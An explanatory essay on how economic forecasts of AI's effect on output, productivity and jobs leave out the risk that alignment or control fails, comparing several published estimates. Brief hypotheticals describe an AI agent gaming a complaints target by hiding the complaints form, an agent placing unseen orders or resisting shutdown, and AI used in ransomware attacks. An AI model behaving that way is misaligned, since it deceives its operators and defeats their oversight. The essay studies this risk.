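# How economic forecasts of AI assume that alignment and control succeed

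## What an economic forecast of AI takes for granted

Economic forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much AI will change output, wages and jobs over the coming years or decades. Economists derive them from studies of which work tasks AI can do, mathematical models of growth, government projections, and surveys such as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which 69 leading economists gave predictions between October 2025 and February 2026. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth, and traces the spread to disagreements about which tasks AI can automate, how quickly institutions will adopt it, and whether it can do research itself. The article does not discuss whether AI systems will keep doing what their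 owners want, or whether anyone could stop them if they did not.

### Output, productivity and the labour share

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of the goods and services a country produces minus the value of those used up in production. The level of GDP is the size of the economy in a given year, and growth is the rate at which that size changes. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) puts US growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 2.2 percent, after adjusting for inflation.

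A new technology can raise the level of output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, or it can raise the growth rate itself. In AI Frontiers' view, electricity and computers did the first. Faster growth compounds, so an economy growing at 3 percent a year instead of 2 would be about 10 percent larger after ten years and about 63 percent larger after fifty.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reports that private firms outside farming raised output by 2.6 percent in 2025 using 1.7 percent more inputs, so TFP rose by 0.8 percent (the figures are rounded). The labour share is the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports a labour share of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the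 lowest in a series that begins in 1947.

Economists usually add AI to this framework as a rise in TFP or as additional capital, and both choices assume that people control it. A rise in TFP means more output from the same inputs, so an AI system that raises TFP is useful by construction. Capital belongs to people, who receive its returns. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026), an essay on economies with artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work), compares ordinary capital with a tractor, which makes a farmer more productive but takes few decisions of its own. Most models also assume secure property rights, which depend on a state able and willing to enforce them. Jakub Growiec, an economist who studies growth and AI, writes that his colleagues treat all AI "by an unspoken assumption" as a tool in people's hands.

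Kulveit concludes that most economic modelling of a world with such AI is irrelevant or misleading. That criticism would be too harsh for an estimate of how much time a software assistant will save an accountant next year. It applies more strongly the further ahead a forecaster looks and the more decisions AI systems make without a person checking them.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Climate researchers also have to describe futures that depend on uncertain events, and their vocabulary is useful here. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, from the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, defines a projection as any description of the future and the path to it. A projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it the most likely one. A scenario is a coherent and plausible description of a possible future, with no claim that it will happen. According to a World Bank glossary,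 projections are also conditional on assumptions that may turn out false.

Economists use the words "forecast" and "projection" more loosely. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) regularly publishes "baseline projections" that rest on an "economic forecast". CBO (2026) describes the budget and the economy over the next ten years if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, and it represents AI as faster productivity growth. By contrast, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) states that it attaches no probabilities to its scenarios.

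The label on a number is a poor guide, so it is safer to ask what has to happen for the number to apply. An unconditional forecast is meant to weigh every possible outcome, including bad ones. A conditional forecast describes what follows if a stated event or situation occurs. An unstated condition is something that must be true for a forecast to apply but that the forecaster does not mention.

### What can go wrong

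Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to reduce customer complaints, and the agent hides the complaints form. The agent is misaligned because it reduces complaints in a way the retailer didn't intend.

Control means that people can monitor, correct and stop an AI system whether or not it is aligned. If a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent starts ordering ten times too much steel, the manufacturer still has control as long as staff can see the orders, cancel them and switch the agent off. It has lost control if the agent can place orders that nobody sees, or can keep running after staff try to stop it.

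Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, as when a criminal gang has an AI system break into a payroll company's network and demands a ransom. The system may be doing exactly what the gang wants, so its obedience to its user does not protect the company.

Economists already have a framework for the first two problems. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, describes the operator as a principal and the AI system as an agent whose goals may differ from the principal's, as a hired manager's may differ from those of a firm's owner. If the agent becomes much more capable than the principal, the gap in what each knows can grow until the principal gets nothing they want from the arrangement. The usual remedies may not carry over to AI. The guide cites a 2015 result by Carroll that a principal who does not know everything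 the agent could do is best served by a simple contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the results. But the proof assumes that no action available to the agent can severely harm the principal.

From here on, "failure" means serious harm from misalignment, loss of control or misuse. A partial failure, like the hypothetical payroll attack, reduces output or trust without destroying the economy. A catastrophe kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control. A catastrophe can also be gradual. The guide describes gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step in firms, governments and culture until they can no longer regain their influence.

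### Expected output with failure included

Expected output is the average over possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability of failure over the period of the forecast, then

**expected output = (1 − p) × expected output if AI stays under control + p × expected output if it does not**

"Under control" here means that none of the three kinds of failure occurs. The equation is true by arithmetic, so people can disagree only about the values that go into it.

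Suppose an economy would produce 100 units in ten years without AI and 110 with AI that stays under control, and there is a 5 percent chance that control fails. If failure would reduce output to 95, expected output is 0.95 × 110 + 0.05 × 95, or 109.25, and most of the expected gain from AI remains. If the same 5 percent chance is of a catastrophe that leaves nothing, expected output is 104.5, and more than half of the gain is lost. A forecaster who reports 110 as expected output has assumed that the chance of failure is zero, and the forecast depends on that assumption whether or not the forecaster states it.

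The equation reflects human prospects only if "output" means output that people can use. This matters in the second half of the equation, because after a gradual loss of control, factories and data centres might run faster than ever for purposes no person chose. Kulveit argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending should probably count as consumption. Measured GDP could then be high during a catastrophe. Even if output is limited to what people can use, the equation puts no separate value on lives.

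A forecaster could reply that 110 was meant as the most likely outcome, not the average. Ciccarelli, Darracq Pariès and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring an uncertain future with the help of scenarios*, explain that a baseline projection at the European Central Bank (ECB) corresponds in theory to the most likely outcome. In the example that is still 110, since a 5 percent chance of disaster does not change which outcome is most likely. The average, 104.5, will never occur in an economy that ends up at either 110 or zero. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) makes the same point about 2020, when the outlook depended on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time. A forecast that averages such different paths can be a poor guide to the uncertainty. The reply justifies using 110 as the most likely outcome,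 but anyone comparing the expected benefits of AI with its costs also needs p and the size of the loss.

### Four treatments of failure

Forecasters deal with the second half of the identity in one of four ways.

| Treatment | What the forecaster does | Effect in the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | Gives output with AI and never raises failure | p is zero, and the reader has to notice |
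| Named and excluded | Acknowledges failure and leaves it out of the calculation | p is zero, and the reader knows it |
| Folded into another parameter | Lets concerns about failure lower some other number, usually the speed of adoption | p is zero, but output under control comes out lower |
| Modelled | Gives failure a probability and a loss | p and the loss have values that a reader can change |

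One catalogue suggests that economic forecasts of AI commonly leave out failures of alignment or control, though such omissions are hard to document. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) tabulates published forecasts, with columns for extra annual growth, the labour share, employment, computing power and consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay). It marks an entry "not discussed" where a forecaster skipped one of these topics, but it has no column for failures of alignment or control.

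The clearest example of a forecast that names alignment failure but excludes it from the model is Sytsma (2025), *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Sytsma compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI systems can replace workers and researchers and be copied as needed. In simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average and ends with about 3.6 times Tool World's GDP. Sytsma says in the summary that Agent World assumes safe and aligned AI, which is unproven, and presents the results as an upper bound. In the limitations section, Sytsma adds that the model "has no notion of AI misbehavior or catastrophe" and refers readers to work by Jones and by Acemoglu and Lensman that includes the risk.

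This is more honest than saying nothing, because a reader who thinks failure has a 10 percent chance knows that the estimate still has to be adjusted for it. But the growth advantage would still be 3.8 points if Sytsma had deleted every sentence about safety, and a newspaper or finance ministry that copies only the figure leaves those sentences out. Kulveit complains of this pattern in the economics of advanced AI, where papers include the hedges but summaries and short references omit them and spread more widely.

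Sytsma offers one way to account for safety, by calculating how much Tool World's unmodelled advantages would have to be worth to offset its slower growth. The figure is between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, and it is lower for planners who are more averse to risk. Sytsma considers this small compared with the value of preventing extinction. But the calculation includes only economic risks, such as uncertainty about how much computing power an AI worker needs. None of the simulated futures includes a failure of alignment or control, so even the most cautious planner's figure doesn't account for one.

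A forecast can also fold the risk of failure into another parameter, which is harder to spot. AI Frontiers contrasts a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will add 1.5 percent to annual productivity growth with models from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that barely reach 0.5 percent. It attributes the gap to regulation, liability and institutional inertia. One of its examples is a hospital that hesitates to use AI diagnosis because it is unclear who is liable when the software misses a tumour. Part of that hesitation is a response to possible failure, but it appears in the forecast as slow adoption. Slow adoption can at worst reduce the gain from AI to zero, whereas a failure can destroy output that already exists. The policy lesson can also reverse, because faster adoption helps when slow adoption is the problem but may spread the damage when the system is unreliable.

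Forecasters who model failure must choose numbers with little data to support them. Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider outcomes ranging from human extinction under misaligned AI to extreme abundance, and assess both the risks and the economic results by their effect on human welfare. They find that even unlikely catastrophes justify large spending on AI safety. They also describe the probabilities as highly uncertain, which is the main reason other economists give no figure.

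### Why a reasonable assumption still needs stating

Leaving out failures of alignment and control can be sensible. Over a two-year horizon, the probability of failure may be small enough to ignore, and an economist who wants to know how automation affects wages learns more by holding everything else constant. Professional habits also discourage economists from modeling failure. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* notes that economists like to study trade-offs, so papers on extreme outcomes such as existential catastrophe may be difficult to publish. Ciccarelli and colleagues write that ECB projections do not usually consider very unlikely events with a huge impact, and they doubt that including them would help monetary policy outside periods of extreme uncertainty.

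Forecasts that depend on uncertain assumptions can still be useful. The Congressional Budget Office's projections assume that tax and spending laws will stay the same for a decade. Hardly anyone expects that, but the projections are useful because they state the assumption and readers can adjust for new laws. In 2022, the European Central Bank's baseline projections took the path of oil and gas prices from futures markets, and they missed the surge in inflation after Russia invaded Ukraine. A separate war scenario, published that March, already put inflation for the year at 7 percent. Staff could build that scenario because they knew which conditions the baseline depended on.

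Kulveit similarly considers a narrow model fine if its builder marks the assumptions and says where they stop applying, but misleading if the builder presents it as a full forecast. He imagines an analysis that relies on ten assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right and each able to overturn the result if wrong. The chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 percent. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, which favors Kulveit's argument, since in practice some of them would be right or wrong together, making it more likely that all ten hold. Even so, readers need a list of the assumptions to estimate that chance.

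The assumption that AI stays under control matters most when people use a forecast to make decisions that change the probability of failure. Sytsma estimates that making AI agents able to replicate themselves sooner is worth about 5 percent of annual GDP for each month gained, or some $1.4 trillion for the United States. The estimate holds only if AI stays under control, and Sytsma warns that rushing could compromise the safety work on which the gains depend. A government could miss this if it read the figure as the cost of each month spent on safety testing.

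## Productivity estimates built up from tasks

Most estimates of how much AI will raise productivity over the next ten years start with individual work tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice. Economists work out which tasks AI could take over or speed up, how many of those are worth the expense, and how much money AI saves on each. Multiplying the three gives the gain in total factor productivity:

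**TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving**

These estimates weight the savings on each task by the task's share of GDP. The weighting rests on Hulten's theorem, which describes how improvements in one activity affect productivity across an economy. If invoicing makes up 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.2 percent. The theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it doesn't cover large failures. It also assumes that market prices reflect what things are worth to society, which isn't true when AI harms bystanders.

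### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known use of the formula is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He takes the first term from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated US work tasks by how much of each AI could do. He weights occupations by their wages and finds that 20 percent of US labour tasks are exposed to AI. He takes the second term from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision (software that interprets images) and found that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of exposed tasks. He therefore estimates that AI will affect 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of the economy within ten years.

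The cost saving comes from two experiments with AI assistants. Noy and Zhang found savings of about 40 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14 percent among customer service staff. Acemoglu takes the average, 27 percent. This is a saving on labour, which makes up only 53.5 percent of costs in the affected industries, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The full calculation is

**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066**

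TFP is then 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP rises more, by 1.16 percent, because firms invest more when they become more productive. Acemoglu points out that this extra investment comes out of consumption and adds nothing to welfare.

Acemoglu thinks even a ten-year productivity gain of 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Diagnosing, hiring and caring for people mostly lack the clear measure of success that grading and transcribing have, so an AI system has to learn them by imitating people instead of from results. Acemoglu classifies about 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumes that AI saves 7 percent of labour costs on the hard ones, half the saving in the customer service experiment. That lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. He has no data behind the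 7 percent, since firms have hardly begun to automate hard tasks.

Acemoglu adds that the gain could be smaller because few firms invest in AI and because reorganising a firm around a new technology is slow and expensive.

### A tenfold difference from the same formula

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the formula and get a productivity gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page with a calculator, shows both sets of inputs side by side.

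| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The largest difference is in exposure. Aghion and Bunel estimate that about 60 percent of US work is exposed, using a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that measures exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of its separate tasks. They also raise the share of exposed tasks worth automating, because the price of computing has been falling by about 22 percent a year, which would make AI profitable for half of those tasks within a decade. Finally, they include an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers' productivity rose 56 percent. Acemoglu leaves that result out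 of his main estimate because he doubts it applies widely.

Aghion and Bunel get between 0.07 and 1.24 points a year using the lowest and highest values they consider plausible. They also estimate the effect by comparing AI with earlier technologies, and get 0.8 points a year if it resembles the computer boom in the United States and 1.3 if it resembles electricity in 1920s Europe.

Their main worry is weak competition, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs. They do not discuss failure, misuse or loss of control. They mention errors only once, in a footnote about French employers who use AI, 51 percent of whom said it reduced the risk of error.

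The calculator lets visitors choose the values, including those of Korinek and colleagues, whose most extreme scenario has TFP rising by 13.4 percent in six years. A visitor worried that alignment or control will fail can account for that risk only by lowering one of the existing terms, and the lowest possible result is zero gain.

### The OECD, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs

Three other widely cited estimates lie within the range that Aghion and Bunel consider, or slightly above it. The first is from the OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, in which Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) followed a similar method. In their 2025 presentation of the work, they multiply the gain on each task by exposure and by an adoption rate of either 23 or 40 percent. They then model how industries buy from one another. This allows for the Baumol effect, in which AI makes some industries much more productive but demand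 for their products does not keep up, so a growing share of spending goes to industries that AI barely improves.

The *Miracle or Myth?* working paper estimates the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. A later paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), estimates up to 0.9 points and finds that the Baumol effect is small as long as workers and capital can move easily between industries.

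OECD economists write about failure, but mostly separately from their estimates. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, covers security risks and the ability of AI to act autonomously and improve itself. World Commerce Review's *Should AI stay or should AI go?*, a column on the same research, lists misinformation among the immediate concerns and "even existential risks" among the long-term ones. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates for the G7 countries, but the risks listed in its abstract are market concentration, the Baumol effect and algorithmic collusion, where pricing software keeps prices high at customers' expense. The OECD work thus names failure but excludes it from the calculation, which the abstract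 of the working paper does not mention.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on the spread of earlier technologies. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that TFP and GDP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than they would be without AI, and that the gain will reach 3.7 percent by 2075. The group warns that data on AI's early effects are limited and that new developments could change the estimated size of the benefit. It has also made a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce US budget deficits by $400 billion over ten years, so assumptions about productivity are already entering public finance projections.

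The Goldman Sachs estimate, from Briggs and Kodnani in 2023, is the most optimistic of the three. Cunningham summarises it as a 7 percent rise in global GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual US labour productivity growth over the ten years after widespread adoption. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. It also rises when workers get more equipment, so the productivity figure is not directly comparable with estimates of TFP. The forecast is explicitly conditional on widespread adoption, but for the gains to last ten years, the systems must also keep doing what the firms using them want.

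| Estimate | Main result | Treatment of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% more TFP after ten years, or 0.53% allowing for hard tasks | Some harmful uses estimated separately and left out of the main result |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points of TFP growth a year | Not mentioned |
| OECD (Filippucci and colleagues) | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year | Named in related work, excluded from the calculation |
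| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% more TFP by 2035 | No loss in the headline projection; the warning concerns limited data |
| Goldman Sachs (Briggs and Kodnani) | 1.5 points of labour productivity growth a year | No loss in the headline figure, which is conditional on adoption |

### Where a failure would enter the formula

A failure of alignment or control has little effect on exposure, because exposure describes what AI could technically do. Eloundou and colleagues' broad measure counts a task as exposed if software built on a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, so the definition already assumes that the work is done well. If a government banned AI from hospitals after an accident, fewer tasks would be open to AI, but economists would normally record that as lower adoption rather than lower exposure.

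The share worth automating is more sensitive, because a firm that has to pay for monitoring, insurance and legal advice will find AI worthwhile for fewer tasks. If these costs reduced Acemoglu's share from 23 to 15 percent, his estimated ten-year productivity gain would fall from 0.66 to 0.43 percent.

Failures can also reduce the average saving, since someone has to find and correct the mistakes. If the saving on labour fell from 27 to 20 percent, the gain would be 0.49 percent. The savings measured in the experiments already reflect some of this work. In the customer service study, the AI tool suggested replies, but employees remained responsible for answering customers. An economist who applies the saving from that study to agents working alone assumes that removing the employees causes no problems.

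How researchers measure savings also matters. For their 2026 estimate, Filippucci, Gal and Schief reviewed seven studies and found an average improvement of 37 percent. According to their supplemental appendix, the studies measured either the time workers saved or the extra output they produced. Neither measure would include a mistake discovered a year later or a cost that fell on another company.

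The formula omits failures that destroy output unrelated to the automated task. Suppose attackers use AI to shut down a country's payment system for a week. Shops lose sales whether or not they use AI, so reducing the estimates of adoption or savings cannot account for the loss. The forecaster has to subtract a separate term, the probability of the attack times the damage. Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to that damage. Electricity makes up a small share of GDP, but a month without it would reduce output by far more than that share, because most other work would stop.

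Forecasters who wanted to fill in this term would find few numbers to use. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies, most published by the end of 2024. Of the research on existential risk, 86 percent was conceptual, relying on argument instead of data.

### Acemoglu's estimate of harmful tasks

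Acemoglu comes closest to filling the gap. He observes that AI will create new tasks as well as automate old ones, and that some of the new tasks will be harmful even though people pay for them. His examples include deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media and AI-powered cyberattacks. GDP counts the revenue from these as output. He estimates that they could raise measured GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP.

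The calculation starts with an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month while everyone else stayed on it. The answers averaged $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, or $53 across the two. But the same users would pay $28 and $10 a month, or $19 on average, to have everyone in their network leave, including themselves. Many people use the platforms only because their friends do, and would prefer that nobody did. Acemoglu assumes that a company could charge users the full $53. Each $53 of revenue then comes with $19 of harm, or about 36 cents per dollar.

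He next estimates how much revenue harmful tasks could bring in. The large social media and digital advertising companies took in $460 billion, equal to 1.64 percent of US GDP. Spending on IT security was at least 0.28 percent, and he assumes that attackers spend a third as much again. The total is about 2 percent of GDP, and 36 percent of that is 0.72 percent. (One passage of the published article gives the result as 0.072 percent, but this is a slip in the decimal point.)

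Harm on that scale would cancel out the entire benefit in his main estimate. The welfare gain is roughly equal to the TFP gain of 0.66 percent, since the extra GDP from investment does not count, and subtracting 0.72 leaves a small loss. Acemoglu does not make this subtraction. He calls the harmful-task figure very speculative and leaves it out of his forecast.

The figure has several weaknesses. It uses the existing revenue of whole companies to stand in for tasks that AI has yet to create, and Meta's and Alphabet's revenue includes sales outside the United States. Acemoglu concedes that only part of digital advertising is manipulative. On the other hand, he ignores people who don't use the platforms. If they are included, the average amount people would pay to have everyone leave the platforms rises from $19 to $30, and the same arithmetic gives a loss of about 1.1 percent of GDP.

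Critics object to the comparison with social media. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu gives no evidence that AI will do similar harm. It also argues that he leaves out useful new tasks without evidence that harmful ones will outweigh them. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) asks whether anyone uses the image generator Midjourney only because their friends do, while wishing it didn't exist. People seem to use it because they enjoy it.

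These are good objections to treating 0.72 percent as a forecast, but they apply mainly to social media and advertising, which supply more than four-fifths of the 2 percent. Cyberattacks are different, because hardly anyone would argue that the victims benefit. Acemoglu nevertheless assigns attacks the same 36 cents of harm per dollar, a ratio derived from students' feelings about TikTok, so attacks and the defence against them account for only about 0.13 of the 0.72 percent. The harm from an attack depends on what it disrupts, which can be worth far more than the attacker spent.

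Even with better numbers, the calculation would leave out most of what can go wrong. It treats harm as a steady annual cost, with no chance of a rare and very large loss. It also assumes that AI systems serve the people who run them, whether those people are advertisers seeking clicks or attackers breaking into networks. The 2 percent therefore excludes any harm from an AI system that turns against its operator.

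### Whether adoption already accounts for unreliability

An economist could defend the simple formula by arguing that firms don't buy technology they can't trust. If AI often fails, fewer firms will use it, so a forecast with a realistic adoption rate will already be lower. Subtracting a separate loss for failure would then count the same problem twice. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) interprets Acemoglu's small estimate similarly, explaining that gains stay limited when AI struggles with tasks where checking the result is "costly or ambiguous".

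The defence works well for failures that the buyer sees and pays for. Suppose an airline's chatbot keeps offering refunds the airline doesn't owe. The airline loses money, notices, and either fixes the chatbot or gets rid of it. Fixing it lowers the average saving and getting rid of it lowers adoption, and the formula can account for both.

But the defence also holds only if the forecasters' adoption rates reflect how much firms trust AI, and there is little sign that they do. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from the costs and benefits of computer vision. Aghion and Bunel raise it to 50 percent because computing is getting cheaper, which does not make AI systems more trustworthy. Penn Wharton's timeline follows the spread of earlier technologies, so it can reflect only distrust of those technologies. If firms are more cautious about AI agents than they were about computers, these forecasts are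 too high even if AI fails only in ordinary, visible ways.

Hidden failures are a bigger problem. The retailer whose AI agent reduced complaints by hiding the complaints form sees fewer complaints and lower staff costs, concludes that the agent is a success, and may extend it to other departments. Misalignment has then increased both the measured saving and the rate of adoption. Acemoglu's hard tasks are especially vulnerable to this. He expects small savings there because AI has no clear measure of success to learn from. Without such a measure, managers can't easily tell whether the AI is doing a good job either, so firms could adopt too much AI in these tasks as easily as too little.

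Even careful buyers can miss rare failures. If an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster at a given firm, nearly every firm that tries it for a year will be satisfied. If failures were independent, a thousand firms would still see about one disaster a year between them, and the others could learn from it. But when they all use the same underlying model, the same flaw could affect many of them at once, and years without an incident would be weaker evidence of safety than they think.

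The defence doesn't cover harm to others, because a firm has little reason to avoid harm that falls on someone else. If a software company uses AI to write code faster and the code lets attackers into its customers' networks, the company keeps the savings while its customers bear much of the damage. Pinter has modelled this kind of harm between firms. Liability law can make the company pay for the damage, and adoption then does respond. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. The gang that attacked the payroll company is an extreme case, because a more reliable AI system would have encouraged it to attack more often.

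The warning about double counting still holds for errors that firms see and pay for. An economist who adds a loss term to one of these estimates should therefore first check that the adoption rate reflects those errors, then limit the term to hidden failures and harm to others.

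## Growth models of highly capable AI

The task-based estimates mostly concern AI that helps a worker finish sooner. In growth models of highly capable AI, AI systems take over whole tasks, and some economists count the systems as additional workers. The projected gains are also much larger, with growth of more than 20 percent a year in some simulations. An economy that hands over this much work depends on AI systems doing it as instructed, but two prominent models, one from the Anthropic Institute and one from the research group Epoch AI, have no variable for whether they do.

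### Five inputs and three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published their model in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI developer Anthropic. The model describes the US economy up to the start of 2030. It divides work into tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract.

Five inputs describe AI: the share of the economy's tasks it affects, how often people use it for those tasks, the productivity gain from each use, the share of use in which it does the work alone instead of helping a worker, and the number of new human tasks that appear for each task it takes over. Two more inputs describe how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly growing occupations advertise jobs.

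| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | | |
| Tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use with no worker involved | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | | |
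| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(The 60 percent starting point for the labour share is a conventional value. The official US measure, at 53 percent, is lower.)

The first three inputs work much as they do in Acemoglu's formula. Multiplying them by labour's share of income gives the approximate gain in TFP. For the substantial scenario, with the 57 percent productivity gain written as a logarithm, the sum is

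**0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032**

GDP rises by more than this 3 percent because firms invest in the machines that do the automated work, leaving the capital stock 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI.

In the extreme scenario, unemployment among people from office, professional, sales and management jobs reaches 17.9 percent, and the wages of those still employed are 11.5 percent lower than without AI. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 33.6 percent higher because labour there has become relatively scarce. Total labour income barely changes, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

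### Where the model assumes control

None of the model's inputs measures whether AI does the work properly. A contract review counts the same even if the AI missed a ruinous clause. When AI takes over an instance of a task, the only thing that changes is that the instance costs less. Firms can hand the work back to people, but only because of price, not because the AI made mistakes. They keep using AI unless the cost of renting machines has risen, relative to wages, by more than AI saves.

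The productivity gains are based partly on trials such as the customer service study, in which people stayed responsible for the result. The gain in the extreme scenario is larger than in those trials, even though AI works alone nine times out of ten in that scenario.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where visitors can run the model with their own numbers, illustrates the last input, new human tasks, with a nurse who checks how well an AI system prioritises patients. In the extreme scenario, AI does more work alone than in any other scenario but creates no new tasks for people, including supervising AI. Existing staff could still do some checking, since people continue to do many tasks without AI.

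According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI systems that help build more capable successors. Korinek and colleagues write that the model in effect hard-codes the gains from self-improvement into its productivity input. A development that could make AI much harder to control therefore appears in the model as higher output per task.

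The paper does test how other uncertainties affect the results. If investors are slow to supply capital, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3 percent above the no-AI path; if they supply as much as firms want at an unchanged return, it is 43.3 percent above. The effect on average wages ranges from a fall of 9.2 percent to a rise of 30.1 percent. Office wages vary even more, from 42.2 percent below the no-AI path to 2.8 percent above it, depending on how quickly they adjust. These tests vary how markets respond and how people divide the gains from AI, but the gains occur in every case.

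Like the MIT Stone Center's calculator, the web page has no setting for harm from AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* notes that the model's lowest setting is zero adoption, in which case the economy continues as usual.

### The caveat and its reception

Korinek and colleagues name catastrophe but exclude it from their model. Their caveats begin with forces outside the model, including catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption, all of which they say "could be important in any of our scenarios." They also describe the scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

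The caveats do not mention fraud, cyberattacks or faulty work by AI systems, partial failures that could reduce output without causing a catastrophe. Even if a three-year economic model can leave out human extinction, readers might still expect it to include the cost of unreliable software.

The timing of the release drew attention to the gap. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reported that three Anthropic researchers had warned the night before that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Gizmodo identified one of them as Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

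Gizmodo complained that the economists neither modelled this possibility nor addressed it. The first half of the complaint is correct. The second is too strong, because both the paper and the web page list catastrophic risks among the things left out, although the web page does so only in a disclaimer below the results and the paper's abstract does not mention them. The two time frames also differ. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, while the model stops at the start of 2030, so only part of that risk falls within it. (Gizmodo's figure of nearly 30 percent unemployment is also far above the 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario, and seems to come from pushing the web page's settings to their limits.)

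Professional economists raised other objections. Anthropic thanks 18 economists, including Acemoglu, for reading an early draft, and lists the criticisms it has yet to resolve. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. None of the listed criticisms concerns AI systems that fail or escape control. The team also put five questions to 10,980 US adults, and none of them concerned failure or loss of control either. The questions covered what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. The median answers imply GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path by 2030.

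### Epoch AI's digital workforce

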